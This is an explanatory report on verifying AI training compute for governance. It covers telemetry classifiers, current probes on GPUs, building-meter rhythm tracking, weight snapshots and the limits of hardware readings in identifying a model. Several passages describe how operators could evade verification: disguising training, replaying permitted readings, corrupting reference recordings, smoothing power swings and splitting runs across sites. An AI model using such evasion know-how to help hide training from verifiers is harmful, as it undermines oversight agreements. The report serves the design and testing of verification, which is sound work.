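A 3% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when the verifier watches many chips. If 10,000 chips are all doing permitted work, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 of them in each 30-second window. A day has 2,880 such windows, so the classifier would raise about 880,000 false alarms a day.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how much training there is to find. In the test, more than half of the windows came from training, and 97.4% of alarms were correct. The same error rates give very different results when training is rare:

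| Chips training, out of 10,000 | Correct alarms per window | False alarms per window | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |

Longer windows barely improve accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% for every length from 15 seconds to two minutes. With two-minute windows, the verifier would make a quarter as many decisions and so raise about 220,000 false alarms a day, but around 300 chips would still be wrongly flagged at any time.

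Acting only on repeated flags could help far more. If errors were independent, the chance of flagging an honest chip five times in a row would be 0.0306 to the fifth power, or about one in 37 million. The 10,000 chips would then produce about one false alarm a week. A chip that was really training would still be flagged all five times about 95% of the time.

But the errors are probably not independent. If the classifier mistakes a program for training, it is likely to do so in every window while the program runs. In the extreme case, the same 306 chips would be wrongly flagged every time, and waiting for repeated flags would clear none of them. The results for longer windows suggest that many errors persist in this way, since random errors should become rarer as a window includes more readings.

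Persistent errors are easier to investigate because the verifier has to ask about each program only once. Grouping chips by job, using the scheduler's records, reduces the work further. For example, the rate threshold proposed by Seferis and Fist would trigger an inspection of the customer running a chatbot on 1,100 H100s. If errors were independent between chips, the classifier would flag about 34 of those chips, compared with about 1,090 if the customer were training. Requiring flags on half the chips in a job would easily separate the two cases. If the chatbot's software resembled training, the classifier might flag all 1,100 chips, but the verifier would have to ask the customer only one question.

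### Where to set the alarm

The classifier estimates the probability that a workload is training, and the verifier decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to choose a low threshold, which catches more training but also flags more honest work. They expect a cloud provider to choose a higher one to avoid accusing legitimate customers.

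They don't publish error rates for different thresholds, so the rates in this example are invented. It assumes that 100 of 10,000 chips are training:

| Threshold | Training caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per window | False alarms per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 10% | 100 | 990 |
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 |

The low threshold finds ten more training chips and creates 980 more false alarms. For large undisguised runs, even a regulator may do better with the high threshold. A 90-day run gives the verifier about 259,000 half-minute windows per chip, so missing one window in ten would not hide it. A low threshold makes more sense if the regulator expects disguised training that scores low in every window, because more windows wouldn't reveal it.

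A false alarm does less harm if the provider can ask its customer for an explanation before telling anyone else. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes mean reporting innocent customers to a regulator. It suggests considering only customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, and following up when the classifier is uncertain. The hardware threshold would exclude most cloud customers, so the classifier's errors would not affect them.

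The verifier also has to decide how much to reveal about the classifier. When Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader the classifier's internal details, it detected between 6% and 100% of the new disguised training, depending on the type of disguise. Retraining it on some of those disguises raised detection of the others to between 43% and 87%. They have released the classifier and invited others to try to defeat it, which should help improve it, but a verifier using a published version would have to keep updating it.

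### What the result depends on

All of these figures depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't alter the counters or feed false readings to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls the software could replay readings from permitted work while the chip did something else, and that no improvement to the classifier would enable it to detect this.

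The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of work in the test. The 3.06% figure averages over inference, simulations, rendering, mining and idle chips, and Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the workloads they didn't cover. Most chips that aren't training in an AI company's data centre would probably be doing that work. The false-alarm rate there could be higher or lower, and a provider would have to measure it on its own customers' workloads before relying on the classifier.

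Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, and each run used at most eight GPUs in a single server. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They expect training across thousands of servers to be easier to recognize because it adds long exchanges between machines, but they haven't tested this. Large clusters may also smooth their power draw to protect the electricity grid, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes, and the study didn't cover this.

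The training runs they describe also don't include reinforcement learning, where much of the work is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating answers took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each step. In the paper's own tests, with shorter answers, it took 49 to 58%. Answer generation runs on the same software that companies use to serve models to the public.

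If an operator puts generation on separate machines, a classifier would probably label those chips as inference and miss that part of the run.

Reinforcement learning may still leave a recognizable pattern. When all the machines work in step, those that finish their answers early have to wait for the slowest, which could produce regular pauses that ordinary serving lacks. However, Gholipour and colleagues describe newer systems that avoid the waiting by overlapping generation with training, which would weaken the pattern.

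## Telling training from other work with power sensors outside the chip

A chip's own telemetry reaches the verifier through software that the operator controls. The verifier can instead own a current probe on a supply cable or a power meter on a building. The operator can still change the readings by changing what the chips do, but it can't feed the sensor a recording of old, permitted work. Two studies from 2026 put a probe on a single GPU, and a third simulated a meter on a whole data centre.

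### A probe on one GPU's supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current in the cable. They clamped it around the supply wires of one NVIDIA H200 and made five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. The coil doesn't respond to steady current, so it shows how the current fluctuates but not the total power the chip draws.

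The recordings cover 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model did inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA (which changes only a small fraction of the parameters), and gradient accumulation (which adds up gradients from several small batches before updating the parameters). Ten recordings of each model on each of these four tasks gave 680 traces. Another 250 came from 25 other activities, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and idling.

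Their classifier uses two random forests, the same kind of model that Rahman and Tajdari used on telemetry. One separates AI work from everything else, and the other separates training from inference. Of the 30 features they use, 22 describe how the signal's energy divides between slow and fast fluctuations, and none depends on the strength of the current. On AI models that were not among its examples, the classifier was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

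The weight update, or optimizer update, at the end of each step is the most distinctive part of training. It is limited by memory and leaves the arithmetic circuits less busy, so the current dips briefly and the remaining fluctuation is mostly slow. Inference doesn't have this dip because it doesn't update the weights.

Almost all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so the probe doesn't need to be as fast as the one in the study. Accuracy was still 95% with 1/256 as many readings, about 38,000 a second.

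Two features of the test probably affect the 97% figure. First, Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update. Five seconds would usually be enough to capture one in a large run, but a program with much longer steps would need a longer recording. Second, all of the inference was prompt processing, the kind most like training's forward pass. That makes the test harder in one way, but it leaves out token generation, which serving machines do for much of the day.

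Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings of training under four disguises:

| What the classifier had as examples | Detection of three of the disguises | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 74 to 100% | 30 to 74% |
| Ordinary work and the other disguises | 99% or more | 48 to 88% |
| The same, plus a separate test for the update's dip | 99% or more | 98 to 100% |

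The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. The separate test looks for a short, deep dip in power with mostly slow fluctuations, so a single update can trigger it. The researchers set its threshold high enough that none of their inference or non-AI recordings triggered it, so it was guaranteed to add no false alarms on those recordings.

A later check suggests that teaching a classifier to recognise disguised training can make it less accurate on honest work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson refitted both versions of the classifier on the published traces and applied them to his own H200 recordings. The version fitted only to ordinary examples labelled 2.4% of honest prompt processing as training, while the version also fitted to disguised training labelled all of it as training. The two sets of recordings used different sampling and filtering,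 and the refitted classifier reached only 91% accuracy on the original traces, so the equipment may explain part of the problem. Even so, a verifier using the second version could wrongly flag all of a company's prompt-processing machines as running training.

### Checking a declaration against recordings

In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what a GPU will do, the verifier records the GPU doing it, and anything unlike the recordings then triggers an alarm. The method doesn't try to recognise training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had already proposed this approach, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested it with sensors outside the chip.

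The declared work in his experiment was generating text, processing prompts and idling. The recordings of this work are the reference, which has two parts. The first part consists of examples that teach the detector what permitted work looks like. The second is a separate set of recordings that fixes the alarm threshold. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculate 25 features for each, similar to the ones Gargiulo and Kulp used.
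2. Fit an isolation forest to the examples. This is a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual window ends up on its own after a few splits, while a typical one takes many, so the number of splits gives a score for how unusual a window is.
3. Set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in the separate recordings exceed it.
4. Score a new window every second. Raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and end it after five in a row that don't.

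Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with a probe like the one in the earlier study, at about 200,000 readings a second. On the test day, he hid 192 episodes of training inside declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut off four of them, and the detector caught the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of those began. For the remaining 141, the median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

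Across five kinds of disguise, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, although it had no examples of training or of any disguise. None of the disguises was designed to evade this detector, but the hidden run that most resembled declared work still came close, scoring at least 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson estimates that different calibration recordings could have moved the threshold as high as 0.641.

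The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. There were no alarms in the less than half an hour it spent generating text, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of up to about six alarms an hour during text generation. Even at the idle rate of one alarm in 8.35 hours, 10,000 idle chips would produce about 1,200 alarms an hour.

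### How a reference can fail

Kimpson also changed the reference to see what would happen if it was incomplete, or if the operator had corrupted it by training during the recordings:

| Reference | What the detector caught | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Text generation only, in both parts | Nothing reliably, since the alarm was usually on already | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
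| Examples of text generation only, threshold from text generation and idling | None of the 188 episodes | None | Silent |
| Training in 5% of the threshold recordings | None of the best-hidden run | None | Silent |
| Training in 7% of the examples | None of an ordinary fine-tuning run | None | Silent |

A silent detector failure is worse than an obvious one because the verifier cannot tell the failed detector from a working one.

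The silent failure with idling requires no cheating, because an inspector could cause it by recording idle time for the threshold but forgetting to include it in the training examples. A detector trained only on text generation gives idling a very high score. The threshold has to rise from 0.569 to 0.786 to accommodate idling, and every hidden episode then falls below it.

A verifier can expose some silent failures by running known training on the GPU and checking that the detector flags it. The working detector flagged 100% of ordinary training windows, and the one with the idling mistake flagged 0.17%. But this check would miss the corrupted threshold, because ordinary training exceeded the raised threshold more than 99% of the time, while the best-hidden run scored below it. The test training therefore has to be about as hard to distinguish from declared work as the training the verifier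 wants to catch.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training, and that the recordings cover several days. In a rough check, a reference from a single day flagged 29% of text generation on other days. He compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads with a template, where inspectors check each warhead against a reference item and the hard part is proving that the reference item is genuine.

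### Why an alarm means "undeclared"

The isolation forest has no information about what training looks like, so its score can't measure how likely training is. Hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI computation all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the isolation forest's alarm was on 99.8% of the time, while a classifier built to recognise training did not flag them. Both results were correct, because the isolation forest detects unusual activity and the classifier detects training. The isolation forest also flagged a run that calculated every update and then discarded it, which produces no trained model.

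An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. The operator may have run a program by mistake or departed from its declaration for a good reason. Kimpson compares this to nuclear safeguards, where an anomaly starts a procedure but doesn't prove a violation.

The method suits a rule that allows a chip to do only what its operator has declared, because every alarm then points to a possible breach. It is less useful to a cloud provider whose customers can run any program they like, because the provider would have to record all of their programs first. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference, the detector flagged every window of prompt processing. Once he included all three kinds of declared work, one detector handled them, but they came from one model with 168 million parameters. He didn't test how a reference would grow for a company that serves many models under changing demand.

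### The rhythm of a training run at a building's meter

The methods above need a probe on every GPU they check. A building's meter adds up the power of thousands of GPUs, which hides what any single GPU does. But the rhythm of a large training run still shows in the total, because its chips work in step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could find that rhythm.

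They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. Their model of training's power use comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study of risks to electricity grids based on published measurements of GPUs and servers. In the simulation, training alternates between computing and exchanging data 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and its power averages about 30% lower during the exchange. Jensen and colleagues report a larger drop, 80%, for a single H100, so a real run might be easier to detect than the simulated ones.

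Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of power use during inference. They treated token generation as irregular noise, with short bursts of power whenever a prompt arrives, and deliberately made this noise strong. In the relevant frequency range, the simulated inference fluctuates more than the simulated training, but its fluctuations are spread across many frequencies, while the training run's are concentrated near one. The false-alarm rates depend on this model, which they haven't checked against a real serving facility.

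Each simulated meter reading covers five minutes. In half the cases, one training run accounts for 90% of the computing load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs make up the rest. In the other half, inference replaces the large run.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

A simple detector looks for one frequency that stands out over the whole five minutes. It caught 98% of the simulated runs when their frequency was steady. But a run slows down whenever its slowest chip or link does, so its frequency varies. When the frequency varied by about 0.1 cycles a second, the detector caught 59% of runs, and at 0.4 cycles a second it caught 23%.

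Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers developed to follow a ship's changing engine note in sonar recordings and that astronomers now use in searches for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the five-minute trace into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds.
2. For each slice, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Divide each by the median for that slice and take the logarithm. The result is the contrast, which is 0 for a typical frequency and 2.3 for one ten times as strong.
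3. Find the path through the slices, choosing one frequency in each, that has the highest score.
4. Declare training if that score exceeds a threshold.

The score of a path is

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps it moves) ÷ 36

A path loses 1 point each time it moves from one frequency to the next. Following a strong rhythm as it drifts is still worthwhile, but jumping between random peaks in the noise loses more points than it gains. There are 23^36 possible paths, and a standard shortcut finds the best one without trying them all. In one example from the study, the best path through an inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

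The researchers set that threshold so that 1% of the traces without a large run would cause a false alarm. The tracker then caught every undisguised run whose rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, 99% of those at 0.8 and 96% of those at 1.5. A nearly optimal test that was given the exact statistics of both kinds of simulated load caught all of them. The tracker therefore lost little by working without those statistics, which a real verifier wouldn't have either.

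### How fast the meter must be

In the simulations, two readings a second were enough for the tracker, although half of the training rhythms were faster than one cycle a second, the highest frequency such a meter can show correctly. The tracker found these faster rhythms at false, lower frequencies. This works only if the meter lets fast fluctuations through. Many meters could filter them out to avoid false frequencies, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

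With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It also fell, to 32%, when each reading was the average power over one second, because that average covers an entire cycle of a once-a-second rhythm and the highs and lows cancel. With half-second averages, detection stayed at 94%.

These are modest requirements for an instrument, but existing monitoring may not meet them. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta describes a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GPUs, where its system reads even critical electrical equipment at most once every three seconds. A verifier probably couldn't find the rhythm in Meta's normal power records and would need a faster meter.

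### A day of watching

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising the run, at 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95% of the five-minute traces at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise they found, a variant they tested separately, hid 73% of traces.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine evidence from many traces. The researchers compared each trace's score with the scores of 5,000 training-free ones. If p is the share of those that score at least as high, the trace contributes

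evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

and the verifier multiplies the contributions together until the product exceeds 1,000. A trace that beats 99% of the training-free ones contributes a factor of 5, and a perfectly ordinary one, with p at one half, contributes about 0.7. An undisguised run would usually beat nearly all of them. At best a trace contributes about 35, so two traces, or ten minutes, could be enough.

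The best-hidden runs take longer to detect. In 200 simulated days of training under the strongest disguise, this test flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence didn't grow on average, so watching longer wouldn't help.

In a small experiment on one A100, the same disguise meant that a model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings for both the disguised and ordinary versions. A frontier developer would probably not accept nearly doubling the cost of a run. But it's uncertain whether the penalty is as large for a model thousands of times bigger, and the researchers tried only a limited number of schedules.

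### What else can produce the rhythm

A building's meter detects a repeating pattern in the load, but work other than training can also produce one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including ordinary computation in a regular loop and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three detectors that use more information than the tracker each labelled at least 97% of the traces as training. Better analysis can't solve this, because different loads can produce the same power trace.

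Some of these patterns come from the equipment. An A100's power controller, for example, produces a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varies. These fluctuations matter less at larger scale because controllers on different cards aren't synchronised. Across 10,000 cards they add up to only about 100 times one card's fluctuation, while the swings of a synchronised training run add up to 10,000 times one card's. A verifier could also keep a list of the patterns that a site's equipment produces. Regular serving work is harder to rule out, because machines that only process prompts under steady demand, or that evaluate a model on a large set of questions overnight, could plausibly repeat the same cycle for hours.

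### What blurs the rhythm innocently

The first complication is that several jobs can share a meter. The eight small jobs in the simulations barely affected detection, because the large run used 90% of the computing power. In a separate test, the three more detailed detectors caught every run that shared its meter equally with unrelated work. When the main run's share fell to as little as 20%, the tracker detected training every time, but the rest of the load was also training and fine-tuning, so the tracker may have picked up another job's rhythm. The study doesn't cover a meter on a cloud data centre with dozens of medium-sized jobs, where each job would have its own rhythm and none would dominate.

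Operators also have good reasons to remove the rhythmic power swings of training. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes growing swings, which utilities worry could damage equipment or destabilise the grid. Operators can reduce the swings that reach the grid by storing energy between it and the chips, or by keeping the chips busy when they would otherwise pause.

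According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), capacitors in a rack's power shelves can smooth power changes lasting from milliseconds to seconds, and site batteries can smooth changes lasting minutes. SemiAnalysis' *AI training load fluctuations at gigawatt scale* reports that xAI installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at its Colossus site in Memphis. Jensen and colleagues designed a rack power supply that turns a sudden drop in the rack's power into a gradual change at the grid over tens of seconds.

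NVIDIA has built energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks and plans to offer it for the older GB200 racks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* gives the capacity as 65 joules per GPU. In a test on a training job, the new power supplies cut peak demand from the grid by 30% and largely removed rapid fluctuations in that demand.

A rough calculation shows how much of a training rhythm 65 joules could absorb. Suppose a step takes one second, with two-thirds of it spent on computation. To flatten the load completely, the capacitors must store

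swing in watts × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1 second

If a GPU's power draw falls 30% from 1,200 watts during the exchange, smoothing out that 360-watt swing takes 80 joules. Smoothing out an 80% drop takes about 213 joules. The capacitors could therefore absorb most of the smaller swing but less than a third of the larger one. With slower steps, more of either swing would remain.

In the simulations, suppressing half of the fluctuation at frequencies near the training rhythm lowered the tracker's detection rate by no more than two percentage points. Suppressing 90% or more of it near the middle of the range cut the rate to between 45 and 63%. Storage large enough to flatten the load entirely would remove the signal from a meter on the grid side, but the simulations didn't cover that case.

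A verifier can still detect the power swings that storage smooths out by putting the meter between the storage and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues point out that metering the storage itself would also work, because a battery that flattens the load has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. For capacitors inside a rack, either option means installing sensors in every rack instead of one per building. Utility Dive quotes Georgia Tech engineer Santiago Grijalva as saying that NVIDIA's solution covers only its high-end systems, which means many older sites won't have it.

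Moving the power sensor off the chip doesn't help when the smoothing happens on the chip. Meta tested software that runs meaningless calculations on each GPU's Tensor Cores whenever the real work leaves them idle. The software can draw up to about 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Meta says it completely removed the training pulses on a cluster the size of a whole region. If Meta based that on its usual monitoring, which is too slow for this purpose, a faster sensor might still detect a weak rhythm.

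Smoothing of this kind could also weaken the cable probe, because software that runs extra arithmetic during quiet phases would probably fill in the dip that Gargiulo and Kulp rely on. Neither study of a single H200 included such software. The software would also mislead a verifier who estimates the size of a run from activity counters, since the extra arithmetic counts as tensor activity but contributes nothing to the model.

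NVIDIA's GB300 racks combine both approaches. The capacitors handle the rapid power swings during training, while the GPUs limit their power at the start of a job and keep drawing it for a while at the end, so that demand falls gradually. Administrators can change the settings for these features with NVIDIA's ordinary management tools, so a verifier would need to know the settings to interpret a power trace.

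### Choosing between the methods

| | Cable probe with a classifier | Cable probe with recorded work | Meter on the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A probe on each GPU to be checked | The same, plus witnessed recordings of all permitted work | One meter per building, or one per rack if the racks store energy |
| Readings a second | 10 million in the study; 38,000 nearly as accurate | About 200,000 | At least 2 |
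| Scale tested | One H200; 17 models of up to 21 billion parameters | One H200; one model of 168 million parameters | Simulated power only |
| Main result | 97% accuracy on unseen models | All 188 hidden episodes caught | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught at 1% false alarms |
| What an alarm shows | The current resembles known training | The GPU did something outside the declaration | The load has a rhythm like that of training |

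None of the studies put a sensor on chips that were training one model together. The results for the two probe methods therefore don't include the pause for exchanging gradients, which a single GPU doesn't have and which should make training easier to recognise. The building-meter method relies entirely on that pause. On a single A100, the training rhythm changed the card's power by only about 0.4%, so measurements from one card couldn't confirm the simulations of this method.

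The amount of data also differs greatly. A probe that takes 200,000 readings a second at 16 bits each produces about 0.4 megabytes a second, or roughly 13 gigabytes a second for the 32,000 chips in the earlier example. The verifier could reduce this by processing each signal next to the GPU or checking a random sample of chips, but someone would still have to install the probes and protect them from tampering.

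If a site declares that it only serves models to users, a fast meter on the building is the cheapest place to start, and the verifier can save the probes for buildings where the tracker raises an alarm. A site permitted to train small models is harder to check this way, because its permitted runs could trigger the same alarm, and the rhythm doesn't show which run produced it or how large the model is.

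## Why hardware readings do not identify the model being trained

Suppose every method described so far worked, and a verifier knew that 32,000 H100s had spent 90 days on one training run of about 10^26 operations. The verifier still wouldn't know which model the operator had trained.

Rules on AI concern how much computation went into a model, what it can do, what data it learned from and what it is for. Hardware readings record operations, bytes, packets and joules. Different models can produce the same readings, so the readings can't identify which model is being trained.

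Computer security researchers call this problem the semantic gap. Software that monitors a virtual machine from outside can read its raw memory and disk traffic, but it has to reconstruct the files and programs that this data represents. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the same difficulty for AI chips. Training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and the two differ at most in their code and data.

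Two models with the same layout and settings give similar hardware readings because the work of multiplying two matrices depends on their sizes and number format, and very little on the values in them. The models need the same number of operations per token, fill the same amount of memory and exchange the same volume of gradients. Their readings can still differ somewhat because the values affect how much energy the chip uses and, in mixture-of-experts models, the text determines which parts of the model run.

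To check a compute threshold, a verifier has to know which operations went into a particular model, because the threshold applies to that model's total. Some other rules don't require identifying the model. The verifier needs to know only the workload type to check a ban on all training at a site, and only the number of chips to check a cap on a cluster's speed.

Cankaya's working paper lists stricter rules that rival states might agree on, such as reporting every model and checkpoint, deploying only approved models and banning uses like covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects that a model's total operations and the share of computing used for training would not show whether an operator had obeyed these rules.

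### Six hard cases

The table shows which of the three quantities a verifier could still establish in each case, assuming the sensors work and allowing for the errors covered earlier.

| Case | Run size | Cluster membership | Workload type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs that differ only in their data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A run that discards every update | Operations, but no model to assign them to | Yes | Appears to be training |
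| A run that pauses and resumes on other chips | Each part, but not the total | Each part separately | Yes |
| Fine-tuning of an existing model | The fine-tuning, but not the original training | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on separate machines | Only the part that updates the model | Often only the updating machines | Training on some chips, inference on others |
| Inference that produces another model's training data | Operations, but not whether they count | Not the link to the other model's chips | Inference |

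Shavit gives the example of a rule about whether a language model's training text contains code for exploiting security flaws. An operator could run the same program twice, once with that code in the text and once without, and all three quantities would be the same for both runs. Better sensors wouldn't help, because none of the three depends on whether the text contains that code.

Processor readings can sometimes reveal something about the data. *TranScope* (2026) describes an experiment with small BERT language models on Intel server processors, in which a classifier used performance counters to distinguish film reviews from random sequences. It was over 90% accurate in most cases. But random sequences differ from English in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that counters could separate two ordinary collections of text. The researchers measured each text ten times, and unless they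 kept the repeats together when they split the data into training and test sets, the classifier could have learned to recognise individual texts. In a large training run, each step mixes many documents, which would make any difference harder to find.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a run that discarded its weight updates. The paper's detector flagged it just as it flagged real training, even though the weights never changed and there was no new model for a threshold to apply to. An operator could also falsely describe a real training run as a hardware test that discarded its updates. Power and activity readings wouldn't disprove the claim, because they don't include the values of the weights.

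An operator can also stop a run, copy its latest checkpoint and continue on different chips. If the whole run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the operator moves it halfway, the readings at each site add up to 6 × 10^25, below California's threshold of 10^26. The checkpoint is the only link between the two parts, and the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fit on one portable drive. Treating the two parts as one run requires evidence that the second started from the first's checkpoint, which chip readings don't provide.

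Fine-tuning creates the same problem with a model that may be years old or belong to another company. Gargiulo and Kulp could recognise fine-tuning as training even on models new to their classifier. The size of the fine-tuning run can also be measured, but it is a poor guide to the resulting model. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. For a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, 1% is 10^23, which 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization would finish in about three days. The same three days of readings could come from improving a frontier model or from training a modest one from scratch.

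### Where training and inference mix

Reinforcement learning makes the workload type harder to identify from hardware readings, because generating the answers is inference and can take most of the time in each training step.

Suppose an operator trains a model with reinforcement learning on 1,000 chips, using 850 to generate answers and 150 to update the model. A perfect classifier would label the 850 chips as inference. A verifier who counted only the other 150 would miss 85% of the chip-hours, although California's law counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold. A verifier who counted all inference would also include every chip that serves customers. The two kinds of inference differ in whether the answers go to the chips updating the model or to customers, and network records show this only sometimes.

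The same difficulty arises when one model generates training data for another. A trillion tokens at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so an operator could carry a very large synthetic dataset to another site by hand. In the EU, the operations used to generate the data count toward the second model's total only if the data stays private, and a chip's readings are the same whether it does or not.

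Whether a computation contributes to training can depend on a later decision. A company might use a model to answer a customer's question in March, then decide in June to train on the conversation. No sensor could have linked the March computation to training when it ran, because the company had not yet made that decision.

Ansari's review of hardware methods warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules, since workload classifiers depend on the two having distinct signatures. The later *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that rules based on training compute miss capabilities that developers add at the inference stage, where a model can sample many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer before it replies. Using illustrative rather than measured figures, Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in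 a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference.

The EU's threshold covers inference that generates private training data but not inference for users, so a verifier in the EU has to work out which inference produced a model's private training data. *Beyond Training* also describes the threshold as not addressing inference, which is true only of inference for users.

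### What side-channel attacks can recover

A good objection to the claim that readings can't identify a model is that physical signals leak details of the programs that produce them, as security researchers have shown many times. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) summarises this work. Some attackers used the power readings that Intel and NVIDIA provide in software to recover a model's architecture, layer types and hyperparameters (the settings its developer chose). Others recovered weights and private inputs from physical measurements of processors, microcontrollers and specialised chips. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of which experts a mixture-of-experts model activated.

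These attacks show that hardware readings contain some information about the model, which refutes a strong version of the semantic gap. But the attacks don't give a verifier a way to identify a model, for several reasons.

Different models can have the same architecture. For example, Llama 3 70B and a version fine-tuned on exploit code can have the same layers, sizes and number format, so an attacker who recovers the architecture perfectly still can't tell which of the two is running.

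Many recent attacks also require the attacker to record labelled traces on a similar device, train a model on them and apply it to the target. This can work well when the verifier has a short list of candidates, and it could expose an operator who declares one architecture and runs another. It can't identify a new model whose traces nobody has recorded, such as the one a frontier training run produces.

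Recovering the weights of a small, finished model on a microcontroller is also much easier than recovering 800 billion parameters that are spread over 32,000 chips and change about once a second.

If the attacks improved enough to identify models, the operator would have a new reason to refuse the sensors. A probe that could recover weights would let the verifier steal the model, and one that could recover text would expose customers' data. Rahman and Tajdari present their nine telemetry readings as privacy-preserving because the readings give no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters, but this also prevents the readings from identifying the model.

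Their claim may also be too strong, since attackers have recovered hyperparameters through NVIDIA's power-monitoring tools. Reading once a second probably leaks much less than reading as fast as the tools allow, so an operator could reasonably insist on a limit on how often readings are taken. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy barely fell with 1/256 as many readings, which suggests that a verifier could accept such a limit.

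### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

To identify a model, a verifier needs evidence about its weights, code or data. Shavit's 2023 proposal is the origin of much of the later work on this, and it has four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly freezes it and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The firmware also saves a hash of the copy where an inspector can find it.
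2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, which contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator has to provide the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
4. On a small cluster that both sides trust, software repeats some of the segments between checkpoints. Each repeat should end close to the next recorded checkpoint.

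The snapshots have to come at random times, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

Weights can identify the training run that produced them because so many combinations are possible. One chip holds millions or billions of weights, and even if each could take only two values, a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations. Only training with the same data and settings, in the same order, should produce nearly the same weights. The verifier can therefore learn from a genuine transcript what data the model was trained on and how many operations the training took. The trusted cluster can also test the finished model's capabilities.

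Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips to catch a large run. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 32,000 of them for one run, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Over a month, each chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 30% chance (0.32 × 0.95) of holding a snapshot from the run. Examining seven chips would give inspectors a better than 90% chance of finding the run.

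Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Shavit calculates that catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23 operations) would take about 24,300 chip inspections a year at an owner with 100,000 chips.

Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and training runs of about 10^25 operations. Catching such runs within 30 days would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Doubling the number of chips would roughly double the number of inspections needed.

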